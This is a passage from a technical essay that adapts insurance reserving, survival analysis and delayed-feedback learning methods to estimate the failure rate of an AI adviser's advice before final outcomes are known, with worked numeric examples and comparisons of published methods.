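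Mack's standard error combines chance variation in future claims with error in the estimated factors, and he estimates both from how much the cohorts' growth ratios differ. The advice table is invented and its ratios are identical across cohorts, so the formula would give zero, whereas real ratios would vary. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, 2026) gives a formula for counts that avoids this problem. It assumes every eventual failure has the same chance F of being visible by now. Under the chain ladder, the number still to come in Q4 then has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 15. Even if the factors are exactly right, the final total could easily be anywhere from 120 to 180.

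### Starting from an expectation

Bornhuetter and Ferguson developed their method for thin or volatile data, so that a "strictly fortuitous event", such as one very large claim, would not distort the reserve. It uses the cohort's own count for the past and an outside expectation for the future.

Suppose that before the fourth quarter began, the developer expected 110 failures per cohort, perhaps from a review of similar advisers. This figure is the prior. At three months, 60 percent of failures normally lie ahead, so the projection for Q4 is

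60 + 0.6 × 110 = 126

The same figure comes from averaging the chain-ladder projection with the prior:

0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 110 = 126

The *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the cohort's own data, therefore equals the developed share. It starts near zero and reaches one when the cohort is complete.

The two methods differ in how they project from an unexpected number of early failures. With a prior of 110 total failures, the developer would have expected 44 by three months, but there were 60. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method treats the 16 extra failures as a one-off and adds them once, which raises the projection from 110 to 126. The chain ladder treats them as a sign that the whole cohort is worse and multiplies them by 2.5, which raises the projection from 110 to 150. One more early failure would raise the first projection by 1 and the second by 2.5.

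It isn't safe to assume either explanation here. If the prior were right, 60 or more early failures would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so Q4 is probably worse than expected or failing faster. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method cannot account for this unless someone changes the prior.

Insurers also have a reason to choose high priors that a developer would not want. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise using a high expected loss when nobody can predict it accurately, because holding too much money is safer than holding too little. They add that it should not be high enough to cause trouble with the tax authorities. In their worked example, the newest year has $4.25 million of known losses and a factor of 1.65 for projecting them to the final total. The chain ladder gives a reserve of $2.76 million, while an expected loss of $7.6 million gives $2.99 million. This caution helps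 an insurer stay solvent, but in training, a deliberately high estimate would teach the model that its advice is worse than it is.

The Cape Cod method calculates the prior from the table itself. It counts each cohort only by the share of its failures that should be visible so far, so the four cohorts count as 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 3.0 complete ones. They have 343 known failures, or 343 / 3.0 = 114.3 per complete cohort. The projection for Q4 is then 60 + 0.6 × 114.3 = 128.6. An extra early failure in Q4 would raise the projection by 1.2, of which 1 is the failure itself and 0.2 comes from the higher average.

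| Cohort | Known failures | Developed share | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, prior 110 | Cape Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q2 | 99 | 0.9 | 110 | 110 | 110.4 |
| Q3 | 84 | 0.7 | 120 | 117 | 118.3 |
| Q4 | 60 | 0.4 | 150 | 126 | 128.6 |

Cape Cod assumes that all cohorts share one underlying failure rate, which is doubtful when training keeps changing the adviser. To address this problem, an actuary named Gluck proposed in 1997 giving less weight to cohorts further from the one being estimated. If each step back in time halves a cohort's weight, the prior for Q4 rises from 114.3 to 126.6 and the projection from 128.6 to 136. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but using it raises the projection by more than seven failures.

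Actuaries have often chosen between these methods by habit. Sriram and Shi show that a single statistical model gives projections of the chain-ladder type when fitted to the table alone, and of the Bornhuetter-Ferguson type when outside information is added as a prior. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck place both methods and Cape Cod in one family. The chain ladder has a diffuse prior, meaning that almost any total for the cohort counts as possible before any failures arrive. Bornhuetter-Ferguson has an informative prior, which in the method's pure form fixes the expected rate so firmly that early failures cannot change the forecast of later ones. Cape Cod has a prior pooled from all the cohorts. Intermediate versions let early results change the forecast by a limited amount.

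On this view, the choice depends on what the developer knows apart from the cohort's own results. For a new adviser unlike any earlier one, a prior based on old cohorts could be badly wrong, but a cohort with only a few early failures provides little evidence by itself.

### How accurate the projections are

Richman and Wüthrich consider the chain ladder "rather accurate" for total claims, citing the profession's successful use of it over many decades. Meyers (2015) tested the method more rigorously in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*. He took 200 tables of claims that American insurers had filed for 1997, 50 from each of four types of insurance, and used later filings to find the eventual totals.

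Meyers tested the predicted ranges as well as the central estimates. If a model's ranges are right, a tenth of the real outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of its predictions, another tenth in the next, and so on. Meyers measured the largest gap between this pattern and the actual outcomes. With 200 tables, a gap above 9.6 percentage points is unlikely to arise by chance.

Mack's model failed on both incurred and paid losses. On incurred losses, which include adjusters' estimates of what open claims will cost, the gap was 15.4 points. Too many outcomes fell at the extremes, so the predicted ranges were too narrow. On paid losses, which count only money already paid out, the gap was 24.9 points, and the central estimates tended to be too high. A popular alternative, which refits the chain ladder to many randomly altered copies of the table, did no better, with a gap of 25.6 points. Both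 methods did worst on personal car insurance.

Meyers had chosen insurers whose business looked stable, which favoured the models. Even with ten years of data and few obvious changes, the models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. The results do not show that projecting is worse than waiting, because Meyers did not compare the two.

Van Oirbeek and Verdonck at first suspected that the random-copy method ignored some of the uncertainty about how bad each year was, but their simulations contradicted this. Even when they made the simulated years differ more and more, the method's 95 percent ranges contained the truth between 93.6 and 96.4 percent of the time. They instead point to Meyers's explanation for the paid losses, that the estimates were centred in the wrong place. The model that corrected the estimates allowed the speed of settlement to change. If insurers start paying sooner, early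 totals rise but the final bill doesn't, so factors from slower years make the projections too high. Projections from Q4's 60 failures could be too high for the same reason.

A prior makes the estimate steadier, but a wrong prior can make its ranges much less reliable. In Van Oirbeek and Verdonck's simulations, Bornhuetter-Ferguson with a correct prior gave ranges 53 percent as wide as the chain ladder's and almost as reliable. When the prior was wrong by 20 percent, the ranges contained the truth 25 to 50 percentage points less often, and more data did not correct this. Cape Cod's ranges also contained the truth too rarely, by 6.2 points with ten cohorts and 3.4 with fifteen, because they left out the error in the pooled rate.

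The advice table shows why a modest error in the expected number of failures does so much damage. Suppose the true expectation is 110 failures but the developer assumes 88. The method then predicts about 53 more failures in Q4, with a 95 percent range of roughly 39 to 67. The true expectation is 66 more, near the top of that range, so the outcome would exceed the range about two times in five. A higher count of early failures in Q4 would not correct the forecast, because the method does not use early failures to predict later ones.

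The number of cohorts also affects how reliable the ranges are. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck tested a method of their own that allows for some of the error in its estimated parameters. Its 95 percent ranges contained the true value 89.2 percent of the time with ten cohorts, but 67.4 percent with four. A developer with four quarters of history should therefore treat any stated range as too narrow.

### Changing the factors by hand

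Actuaries rarely use the calculated factors unchanged, because they know past patterns may not hold. Bornhuetter and Ferguson averaged only the latest three years and allowed for "judgment adjustments" where they saw a trend. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026) lists what actuaries routinely do today. They drop a ratio distorted by a one-off event or a data error, give recent periods more weight, smooth jagged factors, or pull them toward an industry benchmark. They compare projections of paid and incurred losses. If they know that settlement has become faster or slower, they shift the whole pattern.

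These changes are often sensible, and they add knowledge the table lacks. But two actuaries who agree about what has changed can still choose different factors. Companies also usually record the chosen factors without the reasons, so a later reader cannot tell a correction for a data error from a hopeful guess.

Marais and Grove propose writing each adjustment into the calculation. The ordinary chain ladder finds the factors that minimize a weighted sum of squared differences between each cohort's growth ratio r and the common factor f. They generalize this to

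Σ w × (r − f)² + Σ α × penalty

where the weight is w = ρᵃ × Cᵞ. Here a is the number of periods since the observation and C is the count the ratio started from. With ρ = 1 and γ = 1, and no penalties, the result is the ordinary chain ladder. A smaller ρ favours recent data, and γ = 0 gives every ratio the same weight regardless of size. Each penalty expresses a belief about the pattern, for example that it should be smooth or close to a benchmark, and α sets how strongly that belief counts. The actuary records these few settings instead of a list of edited factors.

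Marais and Grove also separate two kinds of judgement. Some adjustments correct how the actuary reads past data, and the actuary can test these by hiding the most recent results and checking which settings predict them best. Other adjustments allow for a change that has not yet appeared in the data. For those, Marais and Grove say a person has to choose the setting, because no past results can confirm it. They demonstrate the approach on one real table, which shows that it works in practice but not that it makes reserves more accurate.

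In the advice table, all the cohorts grew at the same rate, so reweighting past data would not change the factors. Only a judgement about the future could change them. If the developer believes that the newest adviser's mistakes come to light sooner, with 50 percent visible after three months instead of 40, the chain-ladder projection for Q4 drops from 150 to 120, which is no worse than Q3. The developer should write down the reason for such a change before the next results arrive, because the change conveniently makes a bad quarter look ordinary.

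### From a failure rate to a label

These methods need little adaptation for monitoring an AI adviser. The developer can keep a table like the one above for each version of the model and estimate its failure rate months before the results are final. The three methods give different estimates for Q4, from 12.6 to 15 percent, but Q4 is the worst quarter under all of them. That may be enough to justify delaying a release or looking more closely at the newest advice.

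The projections also produce forecasts that the developer can check soon. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend calculating how many claims should emerge in the coming year, splitting that number by quarter, and comparing it with the actual claims. The chain ladder projects that 45 more failures from Q4 will emerge by the end of March, while the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method projects 33. The difference of 12 is only one to two times the chance variation in such counts, so one quarter's result would be useful but not conclusive evidence about which method is more accurate.

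Different kinds of advice may need separate tables. Bornhuetter and Ferguson warn against combining types of insurance that develop at different speeds, because this causes errors when one type grows faster than the other. Suppose 60 percent of failures in loan advice are visible after three months, but only 20 percent of those in takeover advice. If each kind accounts for half of the final failures, the combined share is 40 percent, as in the table. If a later cohort ends with 80 loan failures and 40 takeover failures, 48 + 8 = 56 of them would be visible after three months, and the usual factor of 2.5 would project 140 failures instead of the true 120. Separate tables avoid this error, but if the developer divides the data too finely, each table will have too few failures to be useful.

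Training requires a verdict on each piece of advice, which none of these methods supplies. The chain ladder implies that about 90 of the 940 pieces in Q4 that have not yet failed will fail, but it does not identify which ones. Insurers can often manage without that information, because they need to set aside the right total. Some actuaries now project claims individually. Richman and Wüthrich use neural networks for this, but they cover only claims already reported.

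An obvious shortcut is to give all 940 pieces the same partial label, a 9.6 percent chance of failure. This makes the average right and still teaches the model something false. Suppose Q4 contains 500 pieces of loan advice and 500 of takeover advice, each with 75 eventual failures. At three months, 45 of the loan failures are visible and 15 of the takeover failures. With the shared label, the estimated failure rates are:

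- loan advice: (45 + 455 × 0.096) / 500 = 17.7 percent
- takeover advice: (15 + 485 × 0.096) / 500 = 12.3 percent

The true failure rate is 15 percent for both kinds of advice. Recording the 940 unfinished cases as successes would have given 9 and 3 percent. The shared label corrects the overall rate but narrows the gap between the two kinds only from 6 points to about 5.4. The model would still learn to prefer takeover advice because failures of that advice take longer to appear. To remove that bias, the developer has to estimate each unfinished case's remaining risk from the kind of advice and how long it has gone without failing.

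## Modelling the delay: survival analysis and delayed-label learning

A developer who knows when in the year failures tend to occur can label each unfinished case according to how long it has gone without failing, and then train on all 4,000 pieces, including the newest. Statisticians developed the tools for this, called survival analysis, largely for medical studies that ended while many patients were still alive. Since 2014, researchers in online advertising have adapted these tools for models that retrain continuously.

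### Survival curves from unfinished cases

Survival analysis works with the *hazard*, the chance that the event happens in a given period among cases where it hasn't happened yet. Forty of Q1's 1,000 pieces failed in the first three months, then 30 of the remaining 960, 20 of 930 and 10 of 910. The hazards are therefore 4.0, 3.1, 2.2 and 1.1 percent. Multiplying the chances of getting through each period gives the chance of lasting the year:

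0.960 × 0.969 × 0.978 × 0.989 = 0.90

An unfinished case can count toward the hazard of every period it has completed and then drop out of the calculation. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses this to build a survival curve from cases of different ages. Suppose a developer has six pieces of advice:

| Piece | Age when last seen | Status |
|---|---|---|
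| A | 2 months | failed |
| B | 3 months | no failure yet |
| C | 5 months | failed |
| D | 6 months | no failure yet |
| E | 8 months | failed |
| F | 12 months | succeeded |

At each failure, the estimator multiplies the curve by the share of pieces under observation that survived it:

- at 2 months, 5 of 6 survive: 0.833
- at 5 months, 3 of 4 survive: 0.833 × 0.75 = 0.625
- at 8 months, 1 of 2 survives: 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125

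The estimated failure rate is 69 percent. Recording B and D as successes would have given 50 percent, and excluding them 75 percent. The estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and its last step depends on only two of them.

Most training algorithms need a label for each case, but a survival curve doesn't supply one. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting solves this by training only on finished cases and giving more weight to those that took longer to finish, because censoring removes more of them. Each weight is 1/G, where G is the estimated chance that a case stays under observation to the age at which this one finished. When B is censored at three months, four of the five remaining pieces stay under observation, so G falls to 0.8. When D is censored, two of three stay, and G falls to 0.533. The weights are therefore 1 for A, 1.25 for C, and 1.875 for both E and F. They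 add up to 6, the original number of pieces, because the method in effect redistributes the weight of B and D to the pieces that lasted longer. The three failures account for 4.125 of the total, which is again 69 percent.

These are a special case of a general correction for samples that under-represent some kinds of case. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the weight for a case with features x as P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), where s = 1 means that the case entered the sample. The correction works only if, among cases with the same features, the outcome does not affect which ones enter.

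### When censoring is not independent

In survival analysis, this condition is called independent censoring. Cases that drop out of view must face the same future risk as cases of the same age and with the same known features that stay. The true failure rate of the six pieces could be anywhere from 50 percent, if B and D both succeed, to 83 percent, if both fail. The 69 percent figure comes from assuming that B and D are typical. That assumption would be wrong if B's client had stopped answering emails because the takeover was going badly.

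Censoring by date can also bias the estimate when the adviser keeps changing, even though the end-of-December cutoff applies to good and bad advice alike. Pooling the four cohorts gives hazards of 192/4,000, 99/2,868, 42/1,853 and 10/910, and a one-year Kaplan-Meier failure rate of 11.2 percent, while the chain-ladder projections average 12 percent. The Kaplan-Meier figure is lower because Q4 has the most early failures and the shortest history, so the hazards for later months come entirely from better cohorts.

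A separate curve for each version of the adviser would avoid mixing good and bad cohorts. But no Q4 advice is older than three months, so Q4 has no finished successes to weight. In the pooled data, the only finished successes are Q1's 900, and each has to represent about four pieces of advice. Kimura and Hino note that importance weights are unstable in small samples. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

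### Cases that never fail

Many survival models were designed for events such as death, which everyone reaches eventually. Most advice never fails at all. A *cure model* allows for this by splitting the cases into two groups, as statisticians did around 1950 for cancer patients, some of whom relapse while others are cured. The share of cases with no event by age t is then

S(t) = 1 − p + p × S₁(t)

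where p is the share that will eventually have the event, and S₁(t) is the fraction of that group still waiting for it. In Q1, p is 0.10 and S₁ is 0.6 at three months, so S is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.96. The model also explains why Q1's hazard kept falling. As the bad advice failed, the remaining pieces were increasingly those that would never fail.

We cannot determine p from young cohorts alone. If 60 percent of Q4's eventual failures are already visible, rather than 40 percent, the final failure rate is 10 percent instead of 15, and the average remaining risk for the 940 pieces with no visible failure is 4.3 percent instead of 9.6. We need older cohorts, or an assumption about the shape of the delay curve, to distinguish a bad adviser from one whose mistakes come to light quickly.

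### Chapelle's model

Olivier Chapelle brought the cure model into machine learning with *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014). Advertisers often pay only when a click leads to a purchase, known as a conversion, so the company placing the ads must estimate the chance of a purchase before bidding. In public data from the advertising company Criteo, 61 percent of purchases came within a day of the click and 19 percent took more than a week, according to *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022).

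Chapelle trains two models together. One estimates p, the chance that a click with given features will ever lead to a purchase. The other estimates λ, the rate at which purchases arrive among people who will buy, and assumes that the delays follow an exponential curve. If a purchase came after delay d, the likelihood of that observation is

p × λe^(−λd)

If no purchase has come after elapsed time e, the likelihood is

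1 − p + p × e^(−λe)

The second expression is the cure model's S(t), with non-buyers corresponding to cured patients. The developer fits the two models together to make all the observations as likely as possible, then keeps the model for p and discards the one for λ.

For advice, the event is a failure instead of a purchase. Suppose Q4's final failure rate is 15 percent, and 60 percent of failures come after the third month. The chance that a piece with no failure so far will still fail is

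0.15 × 0.6 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.94 = 0.096

This is a soft label, which replaces the 0 the developer would assign by recording the piece as a success. If the other failures follow Q1's timing, the label falls to 0.050 at six months, 0.017 at nine and 0 at twelve.

The soft label also shows how Chapelle's formula changes the model. In training, each case pushes the estimate p toward its label with a force equal to the gap between them. At p = 0.15, Q4's 60 failures each push it up with a force of 0.85, for a total of 51. The 940 silent pieces, whose soft label is 0.096, each push it down with a force of 0.15 − 0.096, also for a total of 51, so the estimate stays at 15 percent. If the silent pieces had a label of 0, the forces would balance at 6 percent.

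Because λ depends on the features of the case, the model can also remove the bias toward advice that fails late. In the earlier example, loan advice fails early and takeover advice fails late, so the soft label at three months is 0.066 for silent loan advice and 0.124 for silent takeover advice. Unlike the shared label, these labels give both kinds of advice the correct estimated failure rate of 15 percent.

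The weak point is the exponential curve, which falls too slowly here. If 60 percent of Q4's failures are still to come at three months, the curve implies that 22 percent are still to come at nine months and 13 percent at twelve. The correct figures for the advice table are 10 percent and zero. The soft label at nine months would be 0.037, about twice what it should be. Advertising delays aren't exponential either. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) found a 24-hour cycle in two datasets, because people tend to browse at the same time each day.

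Chapelle's model still predicts better than a model that ignores the delay. When Yasui and colleagues tested both on the Criteo data, Chapelle's model had an average logarithmic loss of 0.3989, compared with 0.4076 for the other. But it took about 140 hours to train on seven three-week datasets, and Chen and colleagues had trouble getting it to converge on a much larger dataset from the shopping site Taobao.

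### Correcting labels in a stream

At Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the advertising model seriously hurt its performance. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) wanted to train on every ad as soon as a user saw it, without storing repeated snapshots of ads whose outcome was still unknown, as Chapelle's model would require. They were predicting clicks on video ads, which could come a minute or a day after the user saw the ad.

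Their system records every ad as a negative at once. If the user later clicks, it adds a second copy of the same case with a positive label and leaves the first copy in place. Among cases with a true click rate of p, each one therefore produces one negative and an average of p positives. The observed rate b is too low, but the error follows a simple rule:

b = p / (1 + p), so p = b / (1 − b)

A thousand pieces of advice with 150 failures would produce 1,150 records, of which 13 percent are failures. The formula recovers the original failure rate as 0.130 / 0.870, or about 0.15. The developer can train a model to predict b and convert its predictions with the formula, or give the records importance weights so that the model learns p directly. Neither method needs an estimate of the delay.

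The formula needs a steady stream, because it uses late failures of old advice in place of failures the new advice has not yet had. Between October and December, the adviser's developer would record 1,000 new pieces of advice from Q4 and 128 failures, 60 from Q4 and 68 from earlier cohorts. The formula gives a failure rate of 12.8 percent. This is far closer to the projected 15 percent for Q4 than the 6 percent visible so far, but still too low, because more than half of the failures came from earlier and better versions of the adviser.

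Ktena and colleagues trained on 668 million ads and measured how much each method reduced the logarithmic loss compared with always predicting the average click rate. With a neural network, ordinary training reduced it by 7.8 percent, Chapelle's method by 12.1 percent, and each of the two new corrections by about 13.5 percent. In a week of live testing, each correction raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55 percent over ordinary training. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, so the gain might be smaller in normal use. A third method was meant to cancel the effect of the earlier negative label whenever a click arrived. It did as well as the others offline, but its training diverged after two days of live use.

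The formula treats a silent case the same way whether it is a minute old or a week old. Yasui and colleagues use weights that depend on age and the other features. If a case has the event on record, its weight is one divided by the chance that an event would be visible by that age. If it doesn't, its weight is the chance that the event will never happen. In Q4, each visible failure gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and each silent piece gets 1 − 0.096 = 0.904. The 60 failures then count as 150 and the 940 silent pieces as 850, which gives the projected rate of 15 percent.

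Yasui and colleagues estimate the weights by setting a cutoff date several days before the end of the data. They label each case as it would have looked on that date, check which of the unconverted cases converted later, and train two models to predict this from the features. This avoids the exponential assumption. A developer of an AI adviser could do the same with Q1 by hiding everything after the third month and checking which of the 960 apparent successes later failed.

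On the Criteo data, the weights lowered the loss from Chapelle's 0.3989 to 0.3928, and training took 2.1 hours instead of 140. In offline tests on three of their own company's advertising campaigns, the improvement was statistically significant only for the one with the longest wait for purchases, a week. A 14-day live test on that campaign brought 31 percent more conversions, but spending also rose by 28 percent, and the cost of each conversion did not change significantly. The old model had bid too little because it underestimated the chance of a purchase, and the weights corrected this.

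### Waiting windows and second copies

A short wait before the first label avoids many of the errors in Ktena's stream, because the fastest conversions arrive within minutes. ES-DFM adds such a wait and still inserts a positive copy whenever a late conversion arrives. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that cases with late conversions then enter the data twice and all others once, so the training data contain too many cases of the kinds that convert late.

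Suppose half the advice is risky, with a 30 percent failure rate, and half is safe, with a 5 percent rate. In Ktena's stream, 500 pieces of risky advice produce 650 records and 500 pieces of safe advice produce 525, so risky advice makes up 55 percent of the training data. Gu and colleagues' method, Defer, adds a second copy of every case once its outcome is known, including real negatives (cases that never convert). Each kind of advice then contributes 1,000 records. The second copies also provide many more certain labels, since conversions are rare and most certain labels are negative.

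The first copies still contain provisional negatives, and importance weights correct for them. If q is the chance that a case converts after the waiting window, the weights are

- positive records: p / (p − q/2)
- negative records: (1 − p) / (1 − p + q/2)

For 1,000 pieces of advice with p = 0.15 and a three-month wait, q is 0.09, so each failure record has a weight of 1.43 and each success record has a weight of 0.95. The full stream has 60 × 2 + 90 = 210 failure records and 1,790 success records. After weighting, these count as 300 and 1,700, so the weighted failure rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15 percent.

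Gu and colleagues compare methods by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. On the Criteo data, adding real negatives to Ktena's weighting method raised the AUC from 0.8348 to 0.8372. Defer reached 0.8394, compared with 0.8429 for a model that received every final label immediately. In live use at Alibaba, the system counted only actions within a day of the click. Defer's conversion rate there was 8.5 percent higher than that of a model that had stopped updating, so part of the gain came from fresher data.

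For slow outcomes, the real negatives arrive too late to help much. The second copy of each successful piece of advice would also arrive only after twelve months. Gu and colleagues shorten the wait, and on Criteo's 30-day conversions Defer performed best with a wait of only three days before labelling a case negative. This works when most purchases come early, but some cases re-enter the data as certain negatives when they could still convert.

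Chen and colleagues object that Defer and ES-DFM give every silent case the same kind of label. Some of those cases will convert, and for them the model should pay the penalty for a wrong positive, not for a wrong negative. Their method, DEFUSE, estimates the chance z that a silent case is a provisional negative, and divides the record between the two labels:

z = q / (1 − p + q)

For Q4 this is 0.09 / 0.94 = 0.096, the same soft label as in Chapelle's model. But DEFUSE trains a separate classifier to estimate this label from later conversions, so it doesn't assume an exponential delay. It also adjusts the weights so that a late conversion, which enters the data twice, has the same total weight as any other case.

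Defer's weights already give the correct 15 percent in the advice example, although Chen and colleagues call the earlier weighting methods biased. If the weights are exact, splitting the records must have some advantage other than removing bias, perhaps in how the methods behave when the estimates of p and q are wrong.

DEFUSE's measured advantage is small. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 30-day Criteo data, it had an AUC of 0.8408, compared with 0.8396 for ES-DFM and 0.8382 for Defer. Gu and colleagues had found Defer ahead of ES-DFM on data from the same source, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on details of the experiment. A better estimate of z would help more, since DEFUSE's AUC rose to 0.8426 when Chen and colleagues gave it the correct labels for which negatives were provisional. In a live test with a one-day limit on conversions, a version of DEFUSE with separate models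 for early and late conversions raised the conversion rate by 2.28 percent.

### Two clocks and several windows

These methods learn about delays mainly by following clicks forward in time. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) also uses each new conversion, by looking back at when its click happened. The system, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, predicts conversions within 30 days but labels each click after a short wait, one hour by default. The chance of a conversion within that wait equals the chance of one within 30 days times the share of those conversions that come that early. For Q4 at three months, the same calculation gives 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The early labels can be used to estimate only the product, so *TWICE* estimates the share from newly arrived conversions.

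Estimating the delay from the ages of the clicks behind today's conversions gives the wrong answer when traffic or quality is changing. Of the 128 failures that arrived between October and December, 60 (47 percent) concerned advice less than three months old, although only 40 percent of failures normally come so early. The share is higher because Q4 has more bad advice than the earlier cohorts.

TWICE corrects for this by comparing the arrivals from each cohort with the total number it expects from that cohort. With the chain-ladder totals, the calculation for the advice is:

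| Cohort | Failures arriving in October–December | Expected total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 | 60 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Q3 | 36 | 120 | 0.3 |
| Q2 | 22 | 110 | 0.2 |
| Q1 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

The last column is the correct delay pattern. In practice, TWICE takes the expected totals from the conversion model's own predictions at the time of each click. If those predictions are off by the same proportion for every cohort, the shares are still correct after rescaling. If they are worse for recent cohorts, the error distorts the delay pattern. TWICE also stops the early labels from changing the delay model, since otherwise training could fit a low early count by lowering either factor.

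Li and colleagues tested many of the methods on the Criteo data with the same neural network. They measured how much of the difference in loss between naive training and training with final labels each method recovered:

| Method | Treatment of unfinished cases | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | records them as negatives | 0% |
| Chapelle's model | soft labels with an exponential delay | 24% |
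| Yasui and colleagues' weights | weights by age and features | 43% |
| ES-DFM | short wait, then late positives | 54% |
| DEFUSE | splits silent cases between both labels | 59% |
| TWICE | learns the delay from new conversions | 90% |

The whole gap is only 0.0106, on a loss of about 0.4, and TWICE's developers ran the comparison. They also tested it live for eight days and counted the results only after every 30-day window had closed. TWICE brought 2.1 percent more conversions and 1.9 percent more revenue than an enhanced version of Yasui's weights. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. These gains are much smaller than those at Twitter in 2019, but the baseline here already corrected for delay.

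MTL-MHOL, the method of Tejera Vicente and colleagues, follows the logic of Kaplan and Meier. It divides the waiting period into four windows and trains a separate output to predict the hazard in each. A case counts toward a window only if it had not converted earlier and its result for that window is known. Multiplying the four survival chances gives the chance that the case never converts. In the advice example, the output for the first three months could learn from all 4,000 pieces, while the one for the last three months would have only the 910 from Q1.

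The method labels a case positive as soon as it converts, but labels a case negative only when the window closes without a conversion. This needs care when outcomes are slow, because the usable labels from an unfinished window would all be positive, as with Q4's 60 confirmed failures. A developer could avoid this problem by holding back the early failures until the window closes.

On Criteo data with a 12-day limit, MTL-MHOL reduced the loss by 36.7 percent compared with always predicting the average, and Yasui's method reduced it by 36.4 percent. The two methods effectively tied, given how much the results varied between test periods. A plain neural network that did not correct for unfinished cases reduced the loss by 28.9 percent, but this rose to 36.7 percent when Tejera Vicente and colleagues adjusted its average prediction using one day of complete data. Nearly all of the two methods'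 advantage over the plain network therefore came from getting the overall rate right. The researchers regard the adjusted result as an optimistic bound, because the overall rate can change again after the adjustment.

### Partial values and reversible successes

So far the outcome has been yes or no, and once an event happened it stayed happened. Two datasets from Taobao relax these conditions.

Some customers buy several times after one click, so the click's value keeps growing. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* covers 7.16 million clicks that led to at least one purchase, and 54 percent of them led to more than one. About 40 percent of the seven-day value came immediately. The researchers in effect give each click its own development factor by training a calibrator to predict how much larger the final value will be than the current one. The calibrator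 uses the customer and product, the time since the click and the number of purchases so far.

The calibrator cannot identify the last purchase, so it raises that value too. After the seven days, the system trains on the true total, which partly reverses the effect of the inflated one. The share of predictions within 20 percent of the true value rose to 26.1 percent, from 25.6 percent for the best simpler method, and the average logarithmic error fell by 7 percent. The same approach could suit advice that a developer judges by the money it makes or loses.

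Refunds cause a different difficulty, because an apparent success can turn into a failure. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, follow clicks for three days to see whether a purchase happens, and for six days in all to see whether the customer returns it. The two delays cause opposite errors. Stopping too early misses some purchases, but it also counts some purchases that will end in a refund. Luo and colleagues therefore multiply two separate predictions:

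chance of a lasting purchase = chance of a purchase × (1 − chance of a refund)

A model that predicted lasting purchases directly overestimated them by 24 percent, while the two-stage model overestimated them by 4 percent. Business advice can also appear to succeed at first and later prove wrong. For example, a merger may close in June and fail the following March. Recording only the first result would make the advice look better than it was, and recording every case without a final result as a failure would make it look worse.

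### Longer delays and fewer cases

Advertising suits these methods unusually well. The delays run from minutes to about a month, so a delay model based on complete data is at most a few weeks out of date. Advertisers also have enough cases to estimate delays for many kinds of customer. The Criteo data contain over 15 million clicks, more than a fifth of which led to a purchase. The AI adviser's developer, by contrast, has 343 failures and can use only ten of them to estimate how often advice fails in its last three months.

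Medicine is closer to the advice problem, because delays run to years and studies often have only a few thousand patients. The standard model there, which David Cox published in 1972, does not require a delay curve. It gives each patient a risk score r. Whenever a patient dies, training compares that patient's score with the scores of everyone under observation at the time:

r(patient who died) / sum of r over all patients under observation

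In the example of six pieces of advice, C fails at five months while D, E and F are still in view. If all four have a score of 1, the ratio of C's score to the total is 1/4. If the model raises C's score to 2, the ratio becomes 2/5. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the product of all such ratios. D's outcome is unknown, but D still contributes to this ratio because it was in view at five months and had not failed.

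*DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2018) replaces Cox's simple formula for the score with a neural network. One of its datasets has 1,980 breast cancer patients, about 58 percent of whom died of the disease during the study. The network ranked pairs of these patients in the right order 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for the Cox model and 50 percent for guessing. The improvement was larger on a dataset of about 8,900 seriously ill hospital patients, from 58.3 to 61.8 percent. A developer with only a few thousand pieces of advice may likewise gain little from a complicated model of the delay.

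Cox's model also assumes that if one patient's hazard is twice another's, it stays twice as high throughout. Loan and takeover advice violate this assumption, because loan advice fails three times as often in the first three months and takeover advice fails more often after that. A Cox model trained mostly on recent cases would rate loan advice as riskier, although 15 percent of each kind eventually fails. The usual remedy is to give each kind of advice its own baseline hazard, but then the scores alone can't be used to compare the two kinds. To compare them, the developer must also estimate the baselines through the twelfth month, which again requires cases that are twelve months old.

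## How the insurance, survival and delayed-label methods relate

The chain ladder uses only failures. Survival analysis also counts cases in which nothing has happened yet, and delayed-label learning turns both kinds of case into training examples. Three professions developed these methods for different data, but the methods overlap despite their different formulas. On the four cohorts of advice, the chain ladder is a survival estimate run backwards in time, and its factor for Q4 equals the importance weight on a Q4 failure.

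### The chain ladder in reversed time

An ordinary hazard starts from the cases with no event at the beginning of a period. A reversed hazard starts from the end of the period. Among the failures that have happened by then, it is the share that happened during the period. By six months, Q1, Q2 and Q3 had 70 + 77 + 84 = 231 failures, of which 30 + 33 + 36 = 99 came after the third month. The reversed hazards are therefore:

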